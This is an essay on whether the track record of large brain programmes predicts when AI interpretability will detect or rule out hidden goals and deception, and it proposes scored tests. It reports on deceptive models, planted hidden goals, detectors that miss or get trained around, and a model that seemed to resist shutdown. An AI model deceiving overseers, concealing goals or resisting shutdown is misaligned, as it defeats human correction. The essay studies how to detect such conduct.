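# What the Record of Large Brain-Science Programmes Implies for Forecasts of AI Interpretability

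## Background: reading AI models, large brain programmes and forecasting from past cases

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Researchers hope to verify a model's goals, which means showing from evidence, to a stated standard, what the model is or is not trying to do. They also hope to detect inner states, which are things people attribute to a model beyond its output, such as a belief, an intention to deceive or, more contentiously, a feeling. Some of the people leading this work have given dates for when they expect to succeed.

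Neuroscientists have made similar promises. Since the 2000s, governments and private donors have funded large programmes whose leaders promised to simulate, map or explain brains, often by a stated year. Many of those years have passed, so anyone can compare the promises with the results. If brain research and AI interpretability are alike enough, the share of promises that brain researchers kept is a reasonable starting point for judging interpretability researchers' current predictions. People disagree about how alike the two fields are.

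### Why a trained network is opaque

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of simple units, which engineers call neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each one by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and outputs a new number that depends on the sum. A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through many layers of these units and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

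A model's weights start out random. The model attempts a task, and a training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough rounds the model is good at the task, but its developers still can't explain how it does it. Holden Karnofsky gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes, December 2022). Someone who looks inside AlphaZero to learn why it made a particular move will find a vast set of connection strengths, and nothing that reads "control the center of the board". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states more generally that AI developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

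A developer can print every weight in an AI model and every intermediate number it computes on the way to an answer. The model is still opaque because developers lack a translation of those numbers into terms that a person can reason with.

### Features, circuits, probes and steering

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a model into understandable parts and show how they interact. Single neurons were the obvious candidates for parts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a participant's account of this work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in image-recognition models that responded to recognisable things, including one that detected cars by drawing on wheel detectors. Anthropic's researchers then turned to language models, where a few neurons had a clear meaning but the vast majority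 responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

Their explanation is superposition, which means that a model can hold more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. The activity of *n* neurons at one moment can be represented as an arrow in a space of *n* dimensions. At most *n* directions in that space can be exactly at right angles to one another, but when *n* is large, far more can be nearly so. Each concept can then have its own direction, though it will interfere slightly with the others. A pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept in this way is called a feature.

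To recover the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It receives the model's activity *h* and has to rebuild it as a sum:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* measures how active that direction currently is. The training penalises errors in the copy and the use of many directions at once, so only a small share of the *f* values are above zero on any given text. Researchers then look at the texts on which a particular *f* is high and try to name what they have in common. When there are millions of features, they use another AI model to do the naming. Amodei reports over 30 million features from one medium-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for genres of music that express discontent. He also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would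 be at most about 3 per cent of them.

A circuit is a group of features that act on one another. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" First, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas through a "located within" circuit. Then Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. A model that had merely memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would give the same answer, but researchers can distinguish the two explanations by intervening. If they suppress the Texas feature partway through and activate one for California instead, a model that works in two steps should answer Sacramento, while a memorised link would still give Austin.

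Probes take less effort and answer narrower questions. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activity differs between true and false statements. They collect a few thousand statements with known answers, record the activity on each one, and fit a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activity values with a cut-off. If the classifier sorts new statements correctly, the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it. The classifier may also have picked up something that merely accompanied falsehood in the examples, such as an unusual choice of words.

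In steering, researchers change a model's internal activity and watch how its output changes. In 2024 Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that researchers have found everything that matters to the behaviour. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, cites work on artificial networks in which an intervention led researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of the network. Researchers have also changed the same output by altering weights outside the part they had identified.

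### Where the comparison with neuroscience comes from

Neuroscientists were recording from single cells, stimulating them and silencing them long before anyone did the equivalent to a language model, so it was natural to compare the two fields. The pessimistic version of the comparison has a precursor in an argument about brains alone. In 2011 Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder and a major funder of brain research, and Mark Greaves disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of superhuman AI by 2045, citing what they called the complexity brake. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

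AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. On this argument, the software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch, and a detailed understanding is unlikely by 2045. This forecast about AI has aged badly, because training produces very capable systems without anybody understanding either the brain or the system. The brake on scientific understanding may still exist, however, and would now slow people trying to interpret the models. Amodei's figures, 30 million features found out of a possible billion, look a little like an example of this brake.

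Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to start mechanistic interpretability, was more hopeful. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he wrote that his job was much easier than a neuroscientist's. One advantage was that he could record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he liked. He did not treat success as assured, noting that countless brilliant neuroscientists had "only started to understand the human brain after decades of research", and he advised exploiting the advantages "as ruthlessly as possible".

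A year later, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argued in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) that neuroscientists had little empirical evidence that their standard analyses quickly find what they are meant to find. She proposed checking them on artificial networks. Her argument complicates the comparison between brain science and AI interpretability, because if the tools are partly to blame for slow progress on brains, interpretability researchers who use them may also progress slowly, however good their data.

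A forum exchange in November 2022 raised the blunt question of why AI models should prove readable when the Human Brain Project failed. The project was a European Union programme whose aims included simulating a human brain. *The limited upside of interpretability*, the post that began the exchange, presents it as a cautionary tale for Anthropic, which had raised $580 million and planned to rely on interpreting large models circuit by circuit. The argument rests on computational irreducibility, the idea that for some systems no simplified model can predict the future state, so the only way to learn it is to let the system run. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far ahead, but ecologists often have no such shortcut for ecosystems. If brains and large AI models resemble ecosystems in this respect, tracing their fine detail will not produce reliable predictions in any reasonable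 time.

Commenters replied that verification may not need predictions of that kind. Nobody can list AlphaZero's next moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win, and "is this model deceptive?" may be a similarly coarse question. They also stressed that it is much easier to get data from a network than from a brain. One commenter, who had worked in neuroscience, added that a single high-profile failure, plausibly caused by ordinary mismanagement and hype, was a poor basis for generalising. That limited objection seems right. The post gives no evidence that irreducibility specifically caused the project to fail, and the neuroscientist it quotes, Peter Dayan, made the more mundane complaint that a large-scale simulation was "radically premature".

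The following month Karnofsky named this hope "digital neuroscience" and wrote that one way it could fail is if models keep growing and stay about as hard to learn from as human brains. He put the chance of "basic mind-reading", enough to tell whether a system is behaving deceptively, at around 50/50 if transformative AI was less than a decade away.

By 2025, writers on AI interpretability commonly used the vocabulary of brain medicine. Amodei wrote of an "MRI for AI" and of a "brain scan" that would pick up tendencies to deceive or to seek power, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) objects that a real MRI shows blood flow and the brain areas associated with certain tasks, but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. On this view, a scan of an AI model might be useful, but it would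 rely on broad patterns of activity and would not explain the mechanism.

The linguist Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. But people designed only the units and the training procedure, not the mechanisms that researchers want to read. Determinism may not help enough either. The essay in The Transmitter cites a result that, in the worst case, a full account of a network's circuits can require a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Fifty neurons have about a quadrillion possible subsets to silence. Real networks need not be worst cases, though, and researchers rarely want a full account.

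*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's notes from Cosyne, the main computational neuroscience conference, reports that Olah told neuroscientists there in 2026 that language models are easier to study than the brain, and that if researchers cannot work out the models, they probably cannot work out the brain either. The reverse inference is much weaker. If brains are the harder case, failure to understand them makes success with AI models less likely but does not rule it out. How much less likely depends on how often brain researchers failed, and at what.

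### The brain programmes

The forum exchange focused on one or two notorious projects, but at least eight programmes or families of programmes are relevant. The budgets below are rounded and mix sums pledged at the start with sums that sponsors later spent, so they give only a sense of scale.

| Programme | Years | Sponsor | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute programmes | 2003– | Paul Allen | $100 million at founding; $500 million pledged by 2012 |
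| Blue Brain Project | 2005–2024 | Swiss government, through the university EPFL | CHF 20 million a year in later years |
| Human Connectome Project | 2010–2015 (first phase) | US National Institutes of Health | $40 million |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | European Union and partners | €1 billion planned; €600 million spent |
| BRAIN Initiative | 2013– | US government, mainly the National Institutes of Health | $100 million at launch; over $3 billion since |
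| Brain/MINDS | 2014–2024 | Japanese government | ¥40 billion |
| MICrONS | 2016–about 2021 | IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder | $100 million |
| China Brain Project | 2021–2030 | Chinese government | 5 billion yuan for the first five years |

"Connectome" in the third row means a map of the connections in a nervous system, either between single cells or between whole regions.

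### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasting from past cases has its own literature. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the method in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department. They distinguish singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. People rely on the first and neglect the second. This leads to what Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take even after many earlier projects have overrun.

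Part of the reason is that small risks add up. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely by itself, but a plan that faces twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5 per cent chance, has about a 64 per cent chance of meeting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Planners who consider the mishaps one at a time tend to underestimate the combined risk.

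Kahneman had made the same mistake. In the 1970s he led a team writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After a year they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recounts asking everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate but had not connected the two. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it.

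The team's first estimates took the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case, while Fox's answer took the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. Those similar cases form the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate, here 40 per cent for failure. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace this kind of forecasting error to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a roughly correct estimate, which should then be adjusted for the details of the case.

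How far they should move it depends on how well such details have predicted outcomes before. In its simplest form the rule is

forecast = class average + *r* × (impression − class average),

where *r* runs from 0, when impressions of a case predict nothing, to 1, when they predict perfectly. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 5,000 copies on average, an editor's enthusiasm points to 50,000, and *r* is 0.3. The forecast should be 5,000 + 0.3 × 45,000, or 18,500. An interpretability researcher who is impressed by recent results is in the editor's position, with the further difficulty that nobody has measured *r*.

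When Kahneman and Tversky proposed their procedure, they acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated it. They also accepted that some questions are essentially unique, with little or no relevant record behind them, such as when researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Reading the goals of an AI model could well be such a question. For cases that look too different to compare, though, they suggest changing the quantity. The costs of developing two unrelated technologies have little in common, but the percentages by which the two projects overran their budgets can be compared, because overruns reflect how realistic planners are. Similarly, no earlier programme set out to read an AI model's goals, but many promised to make sense of a very large network of neurons by a certain date, and we can calculate the share of those promises that they kept.

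## Stating the interpretability forecasts so that they can be checked

To work out what share of its promises a group of researchers kept, we must first decide what would count as keeping each one. Interpretability forecasts are hard to score because most rely on words such as "reliably" or "solve". Two fair-minded people could look at the same results in 2028 and disagree about whether a forecast had come true.

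The statements also include a mix of goals, forecasts and hopes. An organisation tries to achieve a goal but may expect to miss it. A forecast is a judgement about how likely something is. Someone who expresses a hope would welcome the outcome but makes no commitment and doesn't say how likely it is. Missing a goal therefore does not prove that anyone forecast badly, although a goal with a public date is still the kind of promise that leaders of brain programmes made.

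### Goals and forecasts from the optimists

In April 2025, Amodei stated a goal and made a separate, more ambitious forecast. The goal was for Anthropic to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he gave no probability of getting there. The forecast was about his "MRI for AI". He saw a realistic path to interpretability becoming "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI", and, if the field stayed on its current trajectory, he would "bet strongly in favor of interpretability reaching this point within 5-10 years". That means between April 2030 and April 2035, so he did not promise an MRI for AI by 2027.

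Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) had set a broader target, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", so by July 2027. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. Interpretability was only one part of the plan. The team meant to automate the search for bad behaviour and for what it called "problematic internals", then deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its techniques caught them. OpenAI was optimistic, but called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed. The team could have missed this target while interpretability succeeded, or the reverse, so the target is a poor guide to interpretability alone.

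In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers split one layer of a small language model, with 512 neurons, into more than 4,000 features. They wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that, for the first time, the "next primary obstacle" to interpreting large language models seemed to them to be "engineering rather than science". This claim has no deadline, but it has a checkable consequence. If the obstacle was engineering, then more computing power and larger autoencoders should have been enough, without new ideas about what the parts of a model are. The researchers also hoped, but did not predict, that the work would "eventually" let them monitor and steer models from the inside.

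The boldest date comes from Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, an interpretability company in which Anthropic has invested. In a mid-2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a host asked him whether people would ever confidently understand a neural network's features, circuits and weights, and in what year. "In 2028 we're gonna figure it all out," Ho replied, and he told the hosts to hold him to it. He was more careful in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the same year, where he called the timeline uncertain and said that success was not guaranteed. It would be unfair to quote only the spoken forecast, because the written statement is closer to a hope.

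Anthropic set a more modest goal in February 2026, with a deadline of 1 October. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed or dropped targets, the company would aim to use interpretability in its alignment assessments, which examine its models' tendencies, to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts of the goal and "high confidence" in the rest, so the goal included a rough forecast. It retired the goal on 19 October 2026.

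### Forecasts from the sceptics

In July 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead", and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. One reason is that deception could be hidden in the part of a model that researchers have not yet understood, even if that part is only 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Another is that attractive explanations often turn out to be partly wrong. Nanda's example is a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned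 out the old fact. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer Rome.

Nanda is sceptical that interpretability will be highly reliable, but he told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful" and that people should combine interpretability with other safeguards. A tool that caught most known problems by 2027 would therefore not prove him wrong.

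Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in the AI Frontiers essay that objected to the MRI comparison. They argue that a model with terabytes of weights is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, and that shortening the explanation removes unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They conclude that "we should assume it will not work out". This is planning advice, not a forecast with odds, and it applies only to the mechanistic approach, which builds up an explanation from small parts. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers read and alter broad patterns of activity across many neurons. If a company met Amodei's 2027 goal with a detector based on that method, both sides could claim to have been right.

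In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao replies to the pessimists that fully understanding neural networks is still a viable aim, because researchers keep finding simpler and more rigorously tested circuits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the whole field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and treat "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability as separate research programmes. They think it is not clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

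### Surveys and prediction markets

Few of these people gave a number. Karnofsky did in December 2022, when he put the odds of "basic mind-reading" at 50/50. Surveys and markets do provide numbers, but rarely on the right question.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in 2023. In it, 912 AI researchers estimated how likely it was that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI correctly explains its own decision process in a way humans can understand. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as 10 to 40 per cent, and only 20 per cent of respondents gave better than even odds. For 2043, the median answer was an even chance that "at least some" leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Part of the increase may come from the easier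 question, since the 2028 question was about typical systems. Both questions are about models explaining themselves to users, but an auditor might detect deception in a model that never gives its users an honest account.

The prediction market closest to Amodei's goal is Manifold's *AI honesty #3*, which uses play money. In December 2025, its 17 traders put the chance of interpretability tools for detecting AI deception by 2027 at 48 per cent. The market's creator would accept a tool that caught 30 per cent of deceptions with almost no false alarms, but not one that caught 1 per cent, so the forecast could come true even if the tool missed most deceptions.

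Manifold's market *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern …?* stood at 26 per cent in May 2026, with 789 traders. It is about whether anyone will find something inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to researchers in AI and cognitive science in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, will decide the answer by his own judgement, so the traders are partly betting on what he will think. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, about a language model from 2019, has a similar problem, because "solved" depends on whether researchers generally accept that they understand most of the model's computations well enough. It stood at 33 per cent in April 2026, with eight traders.

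Other questions are easy to settle but measure the wrong thing. In Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), traders bet on progress through a list that Nanda published in December 2022. The market resolved at 14 per cent, but the rule counted any problem that somebody had worked on, whether or not they had solved it. In October 2024 the median forecast of 75 people on Metaculus's *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* was about 6,970 papers from 2021 through 2026, but researchers could publish twice that number without being able to verify anything about a model's goals.

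### What "reliably detect most model problems by 2027" leaves open

"By 2027" could mean before 1 January 2027 or before the end of 2027. As of early December 2026, Anthropic has less than four weeks left on the first reading and nearly thirteen months on the second.

"Problems" is a vaguer term. Amodei's list of what a brain scan should identify includes tendencies to lie, power-seeking, flaws in jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, "and much more". Some of these are dispositions, some are security holes, and a cognitive strength is not a problem. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out a further difficulty with deception, which is that calling a model strategically deceptive attributes beliefs and desires to it, whereas interpretability researchers have mostly described algorithms.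 There is no agreed way to get from one description to the other.

A forecast that interpretability will detect "most" of a model's problems can be checked only if researchers know roughly how many problems the model has. They can count how many problems on a list they detect, but they do not know how many are missing from the list. A simple count also treats every problem alike, so a company that found nine minor jailbreaks and missed one plan to seize power would have found 90 per cent of the problems.

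"Reliably" covers two error rates, one for missed problems and one for false alarms. Suppose a tool monitors a million conversations, of which 100 involve deception. If it catches 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones, it will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The same error rates would be much less of a burden for a company that scans a dozen models a year and can investigate every alarm.

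The word "interpretability" is also ambiguous, because investigators usually combine several methods. A team might find a fault mainly by talking to the model and then confirm it by looking inside. Anthropic's 2026 goal resolved this ambiguity by requiring a signal beyond behavioural tests, but it did not specify how to measure that signal. Another goal in the same archive, on finding jailbreaks, was easier to check. Anthropic promised an internal method at least as good as the outside participants in its reward scheme, and in October 2026 it reported that its system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. On interpretability, it wrote that the methods had become "an important part" of its assessments, but gave no comparable figure. Anthropic graded itself on both goals, but the 24 comparisons give outsiders a specific result to dispute.

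### Four levels of claim

Much of the disagreement about interpretability goes away once people say how much they expect researchers to be able to read from a model. We can divide this into four levels, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

At level 1, researchers explain a single behaviour, such as how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Eiffel Tower experiment is a warning that an explanation can pass a few tests and still be wrong about the mechanism.

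At level 2, they detect known kinds of problem by deciding in advance what to look for, collecting examples and building a detector. Smith and Chughtai (2025) stress that evaluating a deception detector requires unambiguous examples of models being honest and being deceptive. Such examples can be hard to label. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that appeared to resist being shut down. His team read its written reasoning, which mistakenly treated finishing some maths problems as a requirement before shutdown. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance fell to zero. Anyone who had used the original behaviour as an example of "self-preservation" would have trained a detector on mislabelled data.

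Level 3 is finding problems that nobody specified. Researchers test this with hidden-goal audits, in which one team trains an unwanted aim into a model and other teams try to discover it. Amodei describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which several teams found the planted fault and some of them used interpretability tools productively. That is encouraging, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. The research agenda in *Interpretability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the related question of how to argue that techniques built on current models will work on future ones.

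At level 4, someone certifies that a hidden goal is absent. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues draw the line between this and detection in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They write that mechanistic interpretability may detect deceptive behaviour but "does not certify a lack thereof". The reason is easiest to see with numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a hidden goal before anyone scans it, *s* the share of hidden goals that the scan catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. After a clean scan, the probability that the model has a hidden goal anyway is

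*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If *p* is 10 per cent, *s* is 90 per cent and *f* is 5 per cent, a clean scan reduces the probability to about 1.2 per cent. But researchers can measure *s* only on goals they know about. If the scan catches just half of the goals that arise naturally, a clean result reduces the probability only to 5.5 per cent, and researchers cannot tell from the scan which figure is right.

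Training can make this worse. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers remove the deception they detect but not the motives behind it, they may select for models that hide it better. Amodei wants developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam and to be very hesitant to train production models on its results. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility of an exhaustive interpretability analysis as the final check before deployment, but judges that the field "currently seems very far from achieving the level of confidence required".

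The question of whether a model has feelings does not belong at any of these levels. Researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then count how often investigators find it. They cannot measure how often a test for feelings is right, because they cannot make models that are known to have or lack feelings. Amodei thinks interpretability has a role in this question because a model's own reports are untrustworthy, since developers might accidentally train it to pretend to be fine. He also thinks that finding computations similar to those in animal brains might count as evidence for giving models moral consideration. There is no agreed standard for judging that evidence, and he gives no date.

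### Three claims with tests, judges and dates

The three claims below replace vague words with numbers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at the time of the test.

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Interpretability tools can detect most known types of problem in a frontier model | Interpretability tools can reliably diagnose problems in frontier models, including problems nobody specified | Developers can certify that a frontier model has no hidden goal |
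| Level | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Test | Outside testers name ten problem types in advance. For each type they prepare 20 versions of a model with the problem and 20 without. The tools classify them from internal activity | Outside testers plant problems of their own choosing in 50 versions and leave 50 clean. Investigators must say what, if anything, is wrong with each | A developer publishes its case for one named model. Outside testers try the same method on 300 versions with planted goals, some trained to evade it, and 300 clean ones |
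| Threshold | For at least six types, the tools catch 18 of 20 and raise at most one false alarm | At least 45 correct diagnoses, at most two false alarms, and a better score than investigators who see only behaviour | No misses and at most 15 false alarms |
| Judge | An evaluator that the developer does not control, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Two such evaluators, using models from at least two developers | Two such evaluators and a panel including known critics, who must also accept that the planted goals resemble ones that could arise naturally |
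| Date | 31 December 2027 | 30 April 2035 | 31 December 2035 |

In all three tests, the developer must not have trained the model against the testers' tools. A published test of a different size counts if the judge considers it equally demanding. If nobody has published a qualifying test by the date, the claim fails. This rule is harsh on a company with a good tool and no outside test, but nobody else could safely rely on such a tool.

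Claim 1 is Amodei's 2027 goal with the later deadline and the narrower reading of "problems". It is stricter than his wording because it requires outside testers. Claim 2 is his "MRI for AI", with the deadline at the end of the five-to-ten-year range. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and someone who thinks 80 per cent is reliable enough should give both claims a higher probability.

Nobody has forecast claim 3 exactly. Amodei's brain scan would have "a high probability" of identifying many issues, which is weaker than a certificate. OpenAI's target came closer, because OpenAI wrote that a solution included evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community. That is why the panel includes critics. We chose 300 trials because a method that missed 1 per cent of planted goals would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without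 a miss (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the method catches at least 99 per cent of goals like the ones in the test. The calculation cannot show that real hidden goals are like those, so the panel has to judge whether they are.

Claim 1 matters most for decisions about whether to release, retrain or hold back a model. Anthropic's policy in 2026 was to run its assessments before publicly deploying any model significantly more capable than those in its previous risk report. A tool that met claim 1 and found one of the listed faults would give a company a strong reason to stop. Finding no faults would be less informative, because a tool could meet claim 1 and still be unable to detect four of the ten types.

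Decisions about whether to deploy the most capable systems would rest on claim 2. Amodei expects tests of this kind to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys models at AI Safety Level 4, a high-risk tier in its safety policy. But he thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and his MRI would follow between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, companies would have to make these decisions three to nine years before they had the instrument. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. For the models it had in February 2026, it relied on its existing assessments and monitoring to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

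Claim 3 would matter for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as giving a model authority that could not later be withdrawn, or switching off the systems that monitor it. Without a certificate, developers would need to keep those systems running however many scans the model had passed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests less demanding options, such as reliably detecting concepts related to deception, or concentrating on the settings where misalignment would do the most damage. These could justify giving a model limited permissions under supervision, and require something closer to claim 1 than to claim 3.

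## Choosing the brain programmes to count and the rules for scoring them

Each of the three claims needs a starting probability, and a forecaster who chooses the comparison cases after learning their outcomes can get almost any number. Starting from the Human Genome Project, for example, gives a much higher probability than starting from the Human Brain Project. Forecasters usually guard against this by writing down which programmes count, and what counts as keeping a promise, before scoring any of them. Nobody can do this blind in 2026, because the outcomes of the best-known programmes are common knowledge. The next best thing is to use rules so plain that a hostile reader could apply them and get the same list.

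### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old woman who smokes heavily and runs marathons is to die within ten years. Women of 60, heavy smokers and marathon runners have different death rates, and she belongs to all three groups. Using only the records of women who fit all three descriptions doesn't help much, because the insurer may have just four of them, and with a few more details she will be the only member of her group.

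Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects all the main accounts of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and not only the frequency definition, as many philosophers had thought. He thought some versions of the other accounts avoid the problem, but only by giving no guidance on what to believe. His own answer was that a probability is always relative to a description. A woman has one chance of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons, but no chance of dying independent of any description. He accepted that this leaves the insurer's practical question open.

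*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot settle an individual case. Three forecasts about interpretability are much closer to the individual case. A forecaster can still name the reference class, give reasons for choosing it and report how much the forecast changes under a different one.

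Memory is a bad way to choose which programmes to count. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a billion-euro project that ends in public quarrels comes to mind easily. I suspect that is why the forum argument of November 2022 began with the Human Brain Project rather than Brain/MINDS, whose promises few people outside Japan could name. Famous successes are also easy to recall and could make the record look too good, but no brain programme has had a success as famous as the Human Brain Project's troubles.

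### Which programmes count

A programme belongs in the class if several teams worked towards shared goals under one funder or management, if sponsors pledged or spent at least $20 million, and if the programme or its leader publicly promised a result by a stated time. The promise must date from 2000 or later, and its deadline must have passed by December 2026.

All eight brain programmes introduced earlier meet the conditions on coordination and money. The BRAIN Initiative is a borderline case because it mostly funds separate laboratories, but they follow a common published plan. The China Brain Project runs until 2030, so only promises that fell due in its first five years can count. IBM's 2009 model of a cat's brain is excluded because IBM presented it as already done. OpenWorm, a volunteer attempt to simulate a roundworm, is excluded because its budget was too small, though its experience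 may help explain why larger programmes succeeded or failed. The exact budget threshold matters little because raising it to $100 million would remove only the first phase of the Human Connectome Project.

Requiring a date matters far more, because it excludes cautious scientists. Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on vision, said in 1998 that researchers would need "at least a century, maybe even a millennium" to understand the brain. His estimate is excluded because it set no deadline that could be missed. The class therefore measures how reliable people are when they are willing to name a date. It is suitable for judging Amodei or Ho, but a poor guide to whether neuroscience as a whole is making progress.

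Funders do some selecting too. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that selection alone can make a set of projects look over-optimistic. For example, five teams might propose the same brain simulation, which would take any of them 15 years, and give honest estimates of 10, 13, 15, 17 and 20 years. The estimates average 15, so the teams as a group are unbiased, but if the funder picks the quickest proposal, the winner will finish five years late. A low score for brain programmes would therefore not prove that neuroscientists are habitually over-optimistic, let alone dishonest. It would still be a good reason for caution about any forecast that attracts attention because it is bold, as Ho's 2028 date does.

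Interpretability researchers may object that no earlier programme resembles theirs, but a manager's sense that a project is unique is evidently not a good reason to ignore the record of other projects. Kahneman and Lovallo blamed bad forecasts on the tendency to see one's own project as unique. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), which calls this tendency uniqueness bias, cites research on IT projects in which managers who saw their projects as unique did significantly worse than other managers. This is only a correlation, and some of those projects may have been harder.

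### How far the rate moves: the megaproject data

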